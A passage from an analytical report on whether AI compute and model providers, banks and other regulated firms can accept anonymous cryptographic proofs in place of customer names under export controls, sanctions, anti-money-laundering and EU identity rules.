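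The rule covers computing "to or for" a listed company, so a licensed customer that runs someone else's program is again a problem. If a laboratory with a Dutch parent rented 800 chips for a Chinese company's training job, the issuer's statement about the parent would still be true, but it would not show who the job was for. The exemption for recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products, also depends on the job rather than the customer.

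Ownership can change between jobs too. According to Morrison Foerster, the control covers later changes of use, even for a data centre operator that had no part in the original export. A provider therefore needs a new proof from the customer during any long job. It should cancel access if the customer can't supply one, even though the customer's parent company may have moved its headquarters for innocent reasons.

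### What counts as knowledge

Under the export regulations, a company has "knowledge" of a fact if it is sure the fact is true or is aware of a high probability that it is. BIS can infer this awareness from a company's conscious disregard or wilful avoidance of facts, so a provider is not protected by never asking who owns its customers.

BIS also publishes general "Know Your Customer" guidance, which warns exporters not to "self-blind" by cutting off information that would normally reach them. This is a serious problem for anonymous checks, because an official could say the whole system does exactly that. The provider's best reply is that it gave up only the customer's name, and still learned the fact that decides whether a licence is needed from someone who had inspected the ownership papers. Under the same guidance, an exporter can normally rely on what a customer tells it if there are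 no warning signs and no specific duty to verify. A statement that an independent issuer has checked and signed is better evidence than the customer's own word.

The reply is weaker when there is a warning sign, or "red flag". The guidance lists customers who are reluctant to explain what a product is for, who have little business background, or who offer cash for an expensive item that buyers usually finance. An anonymous customer who pays from an untraceable deposit can look like all three. The exporter then has to ask questions and resolve the doubt before going ahead.

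The customer may be able to answer without giving a name. If the provider asks whether a 20% investor is a state body, the laboratory can ask the issuer, which knows the investor, and return with a signed "no". This would work for questions with short factual answers, but less well for doubts about the laboratory's own honesty, because a compliance officer would want to see the website, the staff and the building.

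BIS's suspended rule on affiliates of listed entities would require exporters to know even more about ownership. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adopts 50% ‘Affiliates’ Rule Across Entity List* quotes BIS as saying that one of its red flags "creates an affirmative duty to determine the ownership" of the other parties. Exporters could no longer just check names against a list, and those that could not determine the ownership would have to investigate further or apply for a licence. That standard is hard to meet with a passport and a company name. A credential from an issuer that has traced the owners might come closer to meeting it.

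Providers may also have trouble getting the ownership data. Parker Poe's *New Affiliates Rule Expands Export Control Risks* (2026) notes that no screening tool on the market can add up ownership across the lists, and that EU data protection law and China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law may prohibit obtaining the data at all. An issuer in the customer's own country could keep the shareholders' details there and send only the conclusion abroad. This could help with EU law, which favours collecting as little personal data as possible. It is less likely to help with the Chinese law, because the problem there may be helping to enforce a foreign restriction, however little data is shared.

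### Records, licences and audits

Exporters must keep transaction records for five years, a requirement the Bureau of Industry and Security lists among the paperwork connected with the affiliates rule. A provider that uses anonymous credentials could store each proof with its date, the issuer's public key and the list of restricted countries that applied that day, so that an inspector could rerun the check years later and get the same result.

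The inspector could not find out which company had used the chips, but could audit the issuer instead. If the papers of all 400 laboratories show that none has a parent in a listed country, then no job that relied on those credentials was run by a laboratory with such a parent. Checking all 400 is a lot of work for one suspicious job, but the result applies to every job that relied on the credentials.

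The method fails if the inspector finds even one bad file. The provider can't tell which jobs belonged to that laboratory, so it can't report them, estimate how much computing they used or show that the total stayed under the threshold. To do so, a provider would need pseudonyms or conditional unmasking, and a contract that obliges the issuer to keep its ownership files for at least the same five years.

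Customers from listed countries can't use the anonymous route for large jobs because their provider needs a licence. BIS decides on licence applications case by case, which it can hardly do without knowing who the customer is. Only customers whose nationality raises no question under the rule could remain anonymous.

Another kind of licence mentions customer checks directly. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for exports of certain chips to China with case-by-case review. One condition is that the recipient uses "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to keep unauthorised parties from getting remote access. A signed proof that a customer is not a prohibited party would serve that purpose, but the applicant would have to persuade an official that checks without names are "rigorous".

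### What the text permits and what a lawyer would advise

Based only on the wording of the rules, a foreign data centre could reasonably argue that it can accept a recent proof about a customer's headquarters, ultimate parent and any owners from listed countries, as long as it counts the chips and sees no red flags. The licence requirement depends on those facts, not the customer's name.

A cautious lawyer would still advise the data centre to collect the customer's name. In a June article about the older rules on chip shipments, Holland & Knight (2026) advised exporters and resellers to investigate thoroughly the corporate structure and headquarters of customers and end users. Morrison Foerster recommends that operators promptly review how the new rule affects their checks, and that those with several sites consider separating the computing they provide to customers from listed countries.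 It also calls some of BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments "contestable". A company that believed its past business was lawful, and now finds BIS suggesting otherwise, is unlikely to want to be the first to defend an anonymous check.

Providers also have an incentive to be cautious. Asking for a certificate of incorporation takes little effort, while a provider that violates the rules could lose the right to receive advanced chips. The privacy benefit of collecting less information goes to the customer.

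A provider could reduce the privacy loss without taking that legal risk by copying the arrangement Apple uses for its AI service. The provider's compliance department could collect the names and ownership papers, then issue anonymous credentials that customers show to the part of the company that runs the chips. If BIS counts companies separately, the provider would have to add a pseudonym for each company, which would remove some of the privacy benefit.

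BIS could remove much of the uncertainty by stating whether a signed statement from an approved issuer counts as due diligence. It is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, so cloud companies and privacy groups have a few weeks to ask for an answer.

### The June order on Anthropic's models

Unlike the November rule, which is about companies and chips, the June order on Anthropic's two models was about people and software. It required a licence before any foreign person could have access. This was a surprising use of export law. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS had long held that a company isn't exporting software when it keeps the software on a US server and lets foreigners use it remotely, provided that they can't download it or receive any code or controlled technology.

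The two tests can give opposite results for the same laboratory. A Chinese citizen at a Dutch-owned laboratory passes the November test but fails the June one, and an American at a Chinese-owned laboratory gets the reverse. To cover both tests, an issuer would have to sign each user's nationality and the location of the parent company's headquarters.

Proving nationality is technically easy, since Rosenberg's zk-creds already works with unmodified US passports. But requiring that proof would have shut out some people entitled to access. The export regulations don't normally treat US permanent residents as foreign persons, even though they hold foreign passports. If the order followed that definition, these residents would have needed a proof based on a different document.

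Once the Commerce Department withdrew the controls, Anthropic no longer needed to separate foreign users from Americans, so it does not seem to have restored access by checking nationality. The public record doesn't show whether the government asked for anything in return. The total shutdown still gives other providers a reason to collect users' nationalities in advance.

The government would need a new basis for some future restrictions of this kind. The November rule formally removed the export classification that the Biden administration had created in January 2025 for AI model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. BIS can still restrict particular users and uses.

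### A stricter rule in India

In 2022, India's national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, issued directions for data centres, cloud companies and providers of virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's network address. These businesses must record each customer's validated name, address and contact numbers, the dates of hire, the network addresses used, the purpose of the hire and the customer's ownership pattern. They must keep these records for at least five years after the customer leaves.

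If the vaccine laboratory rents chips from an Indian cloud company, the company must record the laboratory's name, ownership pattern and purpose. An anonymous credential could supply the ownership pattern and perhaps the purpose, but not the name. ExpressVPN, whose business depends on not keeping such records, responded to the requirement by removing its servers from India.

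## Whether financial and identity regulators accept proofs in place of names

Banks in most countries have to collect the kind of details that CERT-In demands from cloud companies. For more than twenty years they have also asked regulators how much of this work they can do electronically, and the answers are the best guide to how officials treat a digital substitute for an identity check. "Digital identity" can mean three different things, and officials often accept one while rejecting another:

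- **A digital credential that shows the name.** The customer sends signed data instead of a photo of a passport, and the bank learns everything it would have learned before.
- **A check by another organisation.** Someone else examined the passport and keeps the copy. The bank relies on the result, usually with the customer's name attached.
- **An anonymous proof.** The bank learns that the customer meets a condition but never learns the name.

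The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the standard that countries write into their money-laundering laws. The United States has a customer identification rule for banks, and separate sanctions that bind every US company. The EU's new money-laundering regulation, 2024/1624, applies from July 2027.

| Rules | Digital credential that shows the name | Check by another organisation | Anonymous proof |
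|---|---|---|---|
| FATF standard | Accepted if reliable and independent | Accepted from a supervised firm that passes on the customer's details | Not accepted for an account |
| US customer identification rule | Accepted | Accepted, but the bank stays responsible | At most, confirms a name the bank already has |
| US sanctions | No particular document required | Allowed, but a mistake is still the provider's violation | Not forbidden, but no protection if it is wrong |
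| EU money-laundering regulation | Accepted at the higher security levels | Accepted from another covered firm | Not accepted for an account |

Of these rules, only the sanctions apply directly to an AI company that just sells access to its models. But a government that wanted customer checks for AI would probably start from the bank rules, as Egan and Heim did in their proposal for cloud companies.

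### What banks must know

The FATF Recommendations (FATF, 2012), last amended in June 2026, forbid anonymous accounts. Banks must identify each customer, verify the identity from "reliable, independent" sources, and keep monitoring the account.

FATF's *Guidance on Digital Identity* (2020) explains how a digital ID can meet this standard. The bank looks up the system's assurance level, a grade for how reliably the system ties a record to the right person, and decides whether that level suits the risk. With a good enough system, a customer who never visits a branch can count as ordinary or even low risk, a useful concession to banks that had treated every remote customer as high-risk.

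The guidance is not binding, and it doesn't relax the need for a name. FATF describes a digital ID system as starting by collecting details such as a name, birth date and ID number and matching them to one person. An anonymous proof withholds those details. If the proof is also unlinkable, the bank can't tell that two payments came from the same customer, so it can't monitor the account over time. A scoped pseudonym would let the bank link the payments, but it would still withhold the customer's identifying details.

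A bank may rely on another firm's check if that firm is under similar supervision. The bank must obtain the customer's details immediately and be able to get copies of the documents on request. Finextra's *FATF zeroes in on digital ID as key to AML compliance* (2019) reported that FATF's draft guidance applied this rule to regulated firms that supply digital IDs to each other. A biosafety body is not a supervised financial firm, so a bank couldn't rely on it in this way. FATF's *Digital ID in brief* puts the ultimate responsibility on the regulated firm, whoever does the checking.

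Under the US rule, a bank must collect a customer's name, birth date, address and identification number before it opens an account, but it can then verify those details with documents or in other ways. In June 2026, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) and the bank regulators proposed a comparable rule for issuers of stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a fixed value. FinCEN's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026) leaves some room for a zero-knowledge proof. The agencies say a private credential could serve for verification if it lets people prove they are who they claim to be "without revealing information other than that fact".

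To open an account under this proposal, the director of the vaccine laboratory would first enter a name, birth date, address and taxpayer number. The zero-knowledge proof would then confirm that these belong to the director, so the company wouldn't need a copy of the passport. That would leave less for a thief to steal, but the company would already have the director's name before it received the proof, and would have to keep it for five years after the account closed.

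The same proposal does not require stablecoin issuers to identify a large group of users. Someone who receives stablecoins from a friend and spends them at a shop never becomes the issuer's customer, because their only contact with the issuer is through software on a blockchain. FinCEN and the other agencies concluded that identifying all such users would be nearly impossible and could cripple the industry. The issuer must still be able to carry out lawful orders, such as freezing particular tokens. Officials can therefore accept unnamed users where a company has no direct relationship with them and keeps some control over the asset. This reasoning helps AI customers only a little, since they send their requests directly to the provider or through a relay that the provider may have forbidden.

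US rules also use thresholds. Money transmitters do not have the full duty to identify customers that banks have, but they must collect identifying details for transfers above $3,000. As with the threshold Egan and Heim proposed for cloud customers, someone has to notice when a customer splits one large transfer into several small ones.

### Sanctions and strict liability

US sanctions law doesn't list the details every company must collect, so an AI company may accept a proof that the laboratory is "clear against the list of 12 March". But the law forbids dealing with blocked persons, and under strict liability OFAC can fine a company that didn't know it was doing so and had no reason to know. If the issuer overlooked a blocked owner, the AI company has broken the law. OFAC considers a company's precautions when it sets the penalty, so having chosen a careful issuer would help reduce the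 fine but wouldn't remove liability.

A company's duties after screening are harder to meet without a name. Since March 2025, companies have had to keep sanctions records for ten years, twice as long as before. They must also freeze a blocked person's property and report it to OFAC within ten business days.

In the earlier example, OFAC lists investor B on 12 March and the laboratory becomes blocked through its owners. Suppose the laboratory still has $5,000 in prepaid anonymous credits. The provider can demand a fresh screening proof with every payment, and since the laboratory can't produce one, its credits are frozen in practice. But the provider can't tell OFAC whose credits they are, or distinguish them from those of 399 other laboratories. The issuer could name the laboratory, but it may not know that the laboratory bought credits from this provider.

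OFAC's guidance encourages companies to improve their screening technology. Van Valkenburgh and Miers wrote in *Tear Down this Walled Garden* (2025) that OFAC had not yet held a workshop on zero-knowledge or selective-disclosure proofs.

### Two European laws with different aims

Under EU regulation 2024/1624, banks and cryptocurrency companies may not keep any account that lets its holder stay anonymous. They must collect a person's names, date and place of birth, nationality and usual residence. A bank can verify these with an electronic ID at one of the two higher assurance levels, including the EU wallet, or rely on checks by another firm that the regulation covers. The ban would probably apply to an account if only an outside issuer could name its holder.

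The EU's Regulation 2024/1183, which created the identity wallet, protects anonymity much better. It bans tracking by issuers and requires the wallet to support unlinkable use when a service does not need to identify the user. Services that accept the wallet must register what data they intend to request and may not ask for more. They must also accept a pseudonym unless EU or national law requires them to identify the user.

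This exception keeps the two regulations from contradicting each other. A bank can insist on a name because money-laundering law requires one. An AI company that sells ordinary access usually has no such legal requirement, so if it accepted the wallet, it would generally have to accept a pseudonym too. It could avoid this by refusing the wallet, as OpenAI and Anthropic now refuse digital IDs. Companies in certain groups, such as very large online platforms, don't have that option because they must accept wallets. The right to a pseudonym doesn't oblige a company to trust any particular issuer's statement that a laboratory is vetted.

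The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also requires data minimisation, which means collecting only the personal data needed for a stated purpose. A bank's legal duty to identify customers largely determines what data it needs. An AI company that chooses to collect passports without such a duty has to justify that choice, and its case is weaker if an anonymous proof would serve the same purpose. It could still argue that it needs names to handle appeals or pursue attackers. The GDPR protects people, not companies, so it covers the passport of a laboratory's director but not the laboratory's licence or the country of its parent company.

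### Why age is the easy case

Regulators have gone furthest with age checks. In June 2022, France's data protection authority, CNIL, published a working demonstration of an anonymous age check that it built with a cryptographer and a government technology unit. The check used group signatures, so a website could confirm that an approved organisation had vouched for the visitor's age without identifying the organisation or the visitor.

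In October 2024 the French media regulator, Arcom, began requiring pornography sites to offer at least one age check with "double anonymity", which it had previously only recommended. In such a check, the site doesn't learn who the visitor is, and the organisation that confirms the visitor's age doesn't learn which site they want to see. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors online recommend the same approach. Britain's regulator, Ofcom, counts digital identity services among the methods that can be effective enough, but doesn't require anonymity.

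It is much simpler to prove that someone is an adult than that they are free from sanctions. Proof of adulthood stays true, so the issuer doesn't need to rescreen anyone. Age also doesn't depend on who owns shares in another company, as sanctions status can. Most of the population is over 18, so each visitor has a very large anonymity set.

The website's duties are also lighter. It has to keep children out, but it doesn't have to freeze a visitor's property, add up how much the visitor has used, or report a suspicious adult to the government. If a teenager borrows a parent's phone, one minor sees a page they shouldn't. That is harmful, but regulators already tolerate some errors in age checks, and most wouldn't demand a file on every adult to prevent them.

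Of the claims the vaccine laboratory has to prove, its licence is most like age, because it is a yes-or-no fact that a public body can sign. Although a licence can lapse, and far fewer laboratories than adults could have made the same proof, the acceptance of anonymous age checks is reasonable support for anonymous licence checks. It is poor support for anonymous sanctions checks, because sanctions status can change without notice and the law punishes honest mistakes.

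### The Treasury consultation and what followed

In August 2025 the US Treasury asked the public how financial firms could detect crime involving digital assets such as cryptocurrencies. Congress had ordered the consultation in the GENIUS Act, the law on stablecoins. The request also covered cryptographic protocols and privacy-enhancing technologies, according to the Texas Bankers Association's *Treasury seeks public comment on innovative methods to detect illicit digital assets* (2025).

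The U.S. Treasury's *Innovative Technologies to Counter Illicit Finance Involving Digital Assets* (2026) reports more than 220 comments, about half of which raised digital identity. Banks and their suppliers wanted clearer guidance, especially on using digital tools instead of keeping copies of physical documents. They also worried that bank examiners would mark them down for using such tools. Some members of the public opposed all identity checks for decentralised finance, including those done with digital tools.

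The Treasury was fairly positive about the technology. It described credentials that one bank issues after checking a customer and that other banks then accept, and noted that zero-knowledge proofs could limit what these credentials reveal. It acknowledged that portable credentials are not yet widespread. It promised guidance on digital credentials and said it would explore with Congress how to let outside companies check identities and issue credentials that banks can accept.

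The blockchain advocacy group Coin Center responded with *Treasury's GENIUS report is encouraging but there is still work to be done*. The promised guidance, FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Treatment of Verifiable Digital Credentials*, followed on 8 September 2026. In it, the agencies confirm that a bank may accept an unexpired mobile driving licence or another government-issued digital credential as identification. The credential must show nationality or residence and carry a photograph or similar safeguard. If the credential comes from a private issuer, the bank must make sure that the issuer authenticates people as carefully as the bank would.

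This answers the banks' question about documents but doesn't help an anonymous customer. A proof that shows only that someone is over 18 and a resident of Ohio gives the bank no name or photograph. The answers also cover only individuals, so they give a bank no guidance on a signed statement about a laboratory's owners. FinCEN and the other agencies stress that they have not changed any legal requirement or created new expectations for examiners.

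The final stablecoin rule could still mention verifiable credentials explicitly. The agencies asked whether it should, and took comments until 21 August. a16z crypto, which invests in blockchain companies, asked them in its *Comment Letter Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* to permit a long list of digital methods by name, including credentials from private issuers. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) expects the final rule in 2027, and issuers would then have twelve months to comply.

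US agencies have also run trials. In 2022 FinCEN and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, had eight teams demonstrate ways to measure how well digital identity checks work. The standards agency NIST is running a pilot in which financial institutions use mobile driving licences. These trials can show whether digital checks catch impostors and how well they fit a bank's systems, but they don't test whether a bank could do without the customer's name. CNIL's demonstration tested whether websites could.

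### The case for reform

Peter Van Valkenburgh of Coin Center and Ian Miers, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, argue that regulators usually need a much narrower fact than a customer's identity, such as whether the customer is a US person or is on a sanctions list. They see no good reason to expose the customer's name to theft or government abuse if the customer can prove that fact. They give the example of Canada in 2022, when financial institutions froze protesters' accounts on government instructions without a court's involvement.

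They also argue that the present system achieves very little. They cite a 2011 United Nations estimate that authorities seize or freeze about 0.2% of criminal money, and a later estimate of 0.1% by the economist Ronald Pol. Compliance may cost roughly $304 billion a year. This figure is extrapolated from surveys that put the cost at $110.85 billion in countries with 36.5% of the world's economic output, by dividing that cost by that share.

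A low seizure rate doesn't show that identity checks fail, because it leaves out criminals who never tried to open an account. Van Valkenburgh and Miers accept that this objection is reasonable, but reply that the checks may be deterring the wrong people, since poor customers give up while organised criminals adapt. They cite the World Bank's warning that badly applied rules help to exclude millions of people from banking. This is good evidence of harm to honest customers, but it doesn't establish how many criminals the checks deter. The public record of AI companies' checks doesn't establish this either.

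Their proposal would introduce the new system in stages:

1. Outside auditors test an issuer's software, including how it protects its keys and revokes credentials.
2. A regulator reviews how the issuer checks its customers, and decides whether this meets the standard a bank would have to meet.
3. A public register lists the issuer and the particular legal duty that its credentials satisfy.
4. A bank that relies on such a credential in good faith is safe from lawsuits and penalties, unless it actually knows of fraud.

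Under Van Valkenburgh and Miers's proposal, regulators would begin with small pilots. A customer without ordinary documents might have a low transaction limit, and proofs from three separate issuers might raise it. Early credentials could still contain names, and regulators would ask for less personal information over time. Van Valkenburgh and Miers believe agencies could start now, because FinCEN can already exempt particular people and transactions from its rules. They want Congress to make the system permanent and eventually require banks to accept certified credentials.

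The second step would be valuable for AI even if banks never adopted it. Today, a model provider that receives a proof from a biosafety body has to judge for itself whether that body is careful. A public register would let the provider rely on someone else's audit. Smaller providers without compliance departments would benefit most.

### The case for names

Investigators usually start with a suspicious event and work towards a person. If the bank has a name, they can get it with a legal order and look for the same person at other banks, but they can't do this if the bank has only an unlinkable proof. Van Valkenburgh and Miers want a system with no back door, in which neither the issuer nor anyone else can reconstruct how a person used a credential. That would rule out the unmasking keys described earlier, which are the main way to let investigators identify the person behind a proof.

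Suspicious-activity reports also depend on names. US banks must send these reports to FinCEN, generally within 30 days, and may take another 30 if they can't identify a suspect. So the law already allows reports without a name, but they are less useful because FinCEN can't easily connect them with reports from other banks. A bank could ask the credential's issuer who the customer is, but asking would reveal its suspicion, and banks must keep these reports secret. If the issuer is a small professional body, it might warn the customer, who is one of its members.

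The reports also show how unreliable names can be. About 1.6 million of those filed in 2021, or 42%, concerned identity, including false records and stolen identities, and they covered $212 billion in suspicious activity. According to the U.S. Treasury, criminals have opened accounts with identities that they probably created with AI. In such cases the name in the bank's files belongs to a victim or to nobody. This is a strong argument for signed credentials, which are much harder to fake than a photo of a passport. But a signed credential that shows the holder's name prevents the same fraud, so this fraud is not a reason to make credentials anonymous.

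A provider that knows its customers' names can also correct an issuer's mistakes. It can look a customer up in a company register, notice a sale of shares in the news, or run its own sanctions check. A provider that receives only a proof depends entirely on the issuer. Apple missed SIS for two years, but it knew its developers' names and could work out what it had paid the company. With unlinkable proofs, it would have struggled to tell OFAC how large the violation was.

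How much of this applies to AI depends on what the provider has to do. US bank law doesn't require an AI company to file suspicious-activity reports on people who ask a model worrying questions. The company's main responses are refusing to answer and banning the customer, and neither requires a name. The argument for collecting names is strongest for the restricted biology and cyber models, where someone may have to find a customer quickly to prevent an attack.

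### Leaving the name with the issuer

One compromise is to let the issuer keep the name while the provider sees only the proof. Piper and colleagues describe cryptocurrency trading pools that already work roughly this way, admitting only approved customers. An outside company inspects each customer's documents, screens the customer against sanctions lists, and adds their blockchain address to an approved list. The pool's software checks the address against that list and receives no identity documents.

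The weakness is that the address is a permanent public pseudonym. Piper and colleagues would replace it with a zero-knowledge proof, and they assume that the pool's owner might try to learn customers' private details. They also want the admission rules to be public, so that customers can see whether the pool applies them fairly. Their prototype shows that software can enforce the compromise, but not that a financial regulator would accept it for a company legally required to identify its customers.

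"The issuer keeps the name" can also mean two different things in an investigation. With a plain BBS proof, the biosafety body has a file on each of its 400 laboratories but can't tell which of them made a particular visit. Police could question all 400, though slowly, but they could not realistically question ten million holders of a more widely held credential. If each visit also contains an encrypted name, the key holders can identify the visitor, but customers then have to trust them. A provider should tell its customers which version it uses, because the phrase describes both.

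Neither version is enough for a bank, because the bank must collect the name itself. A model provider has more freedom as long as no law requires it to identify its customers. If a law did, the provider could use the split suggested earlier for cloud companies, in which only the compliance department sees names. The company as a whole would then have the required records, but it still couldn't monitor a named customer's activity over time, which banks must do.

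### Who is liable for the issuer's mistakes

Suppose the biosafety body overlooks investor B and signs "clear", and the model provider serves the laboratory for a month. Under US sanctions law, the provider is liable for its own dealings with the laboratory. The biosafety body may also be liable if it provided a service to a blocked customer, but this doesn't excuse the provider. Financial regulators take a similar view of identification. Under the stablecoin proposal, a company that relies on another institution's check needs a contract and a yearly certification from that institution, and remains responsible.

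The provider can ask the issuer to promise compensation. If the biosafety body had to cover a penalty as large as Apple's $466,912 and split it among 400 laboratories, each would pay about $1,167. Most laboratories could afford that once. But penalties can be far larger, and a small issuer might go bankrupt and leave the provider to pay. Compensation also can't restore the provider's reputation or its standing with the government.

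The good-faith protection that Van Valkenburgh and Miers propose would remove this risk for providers, but it would also give them less reason to choose careful issuers. Audits would help with that. A larger problem is that a provider would lose its protection only if it actually knew of fraud, so one that ignored obvious warnings could stay protected. Under the export rules, by contrast, consciously disregarding such warnings can count as knowledge.

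A narrower protection would probably be easier for regulators to accept. It could apply only if the issuer has passed an audit, the proof is recent, and the provider has seen no warning signs and stops service promptly after a revocation. The issuer would also have to keep its files for the full ten years and answer lawful requests within a fixed time. For the sanctions check, OFAC or Congress would have to grant this protection, because a contract between the provider and the biosafety body can't change the provider's liability to the government.
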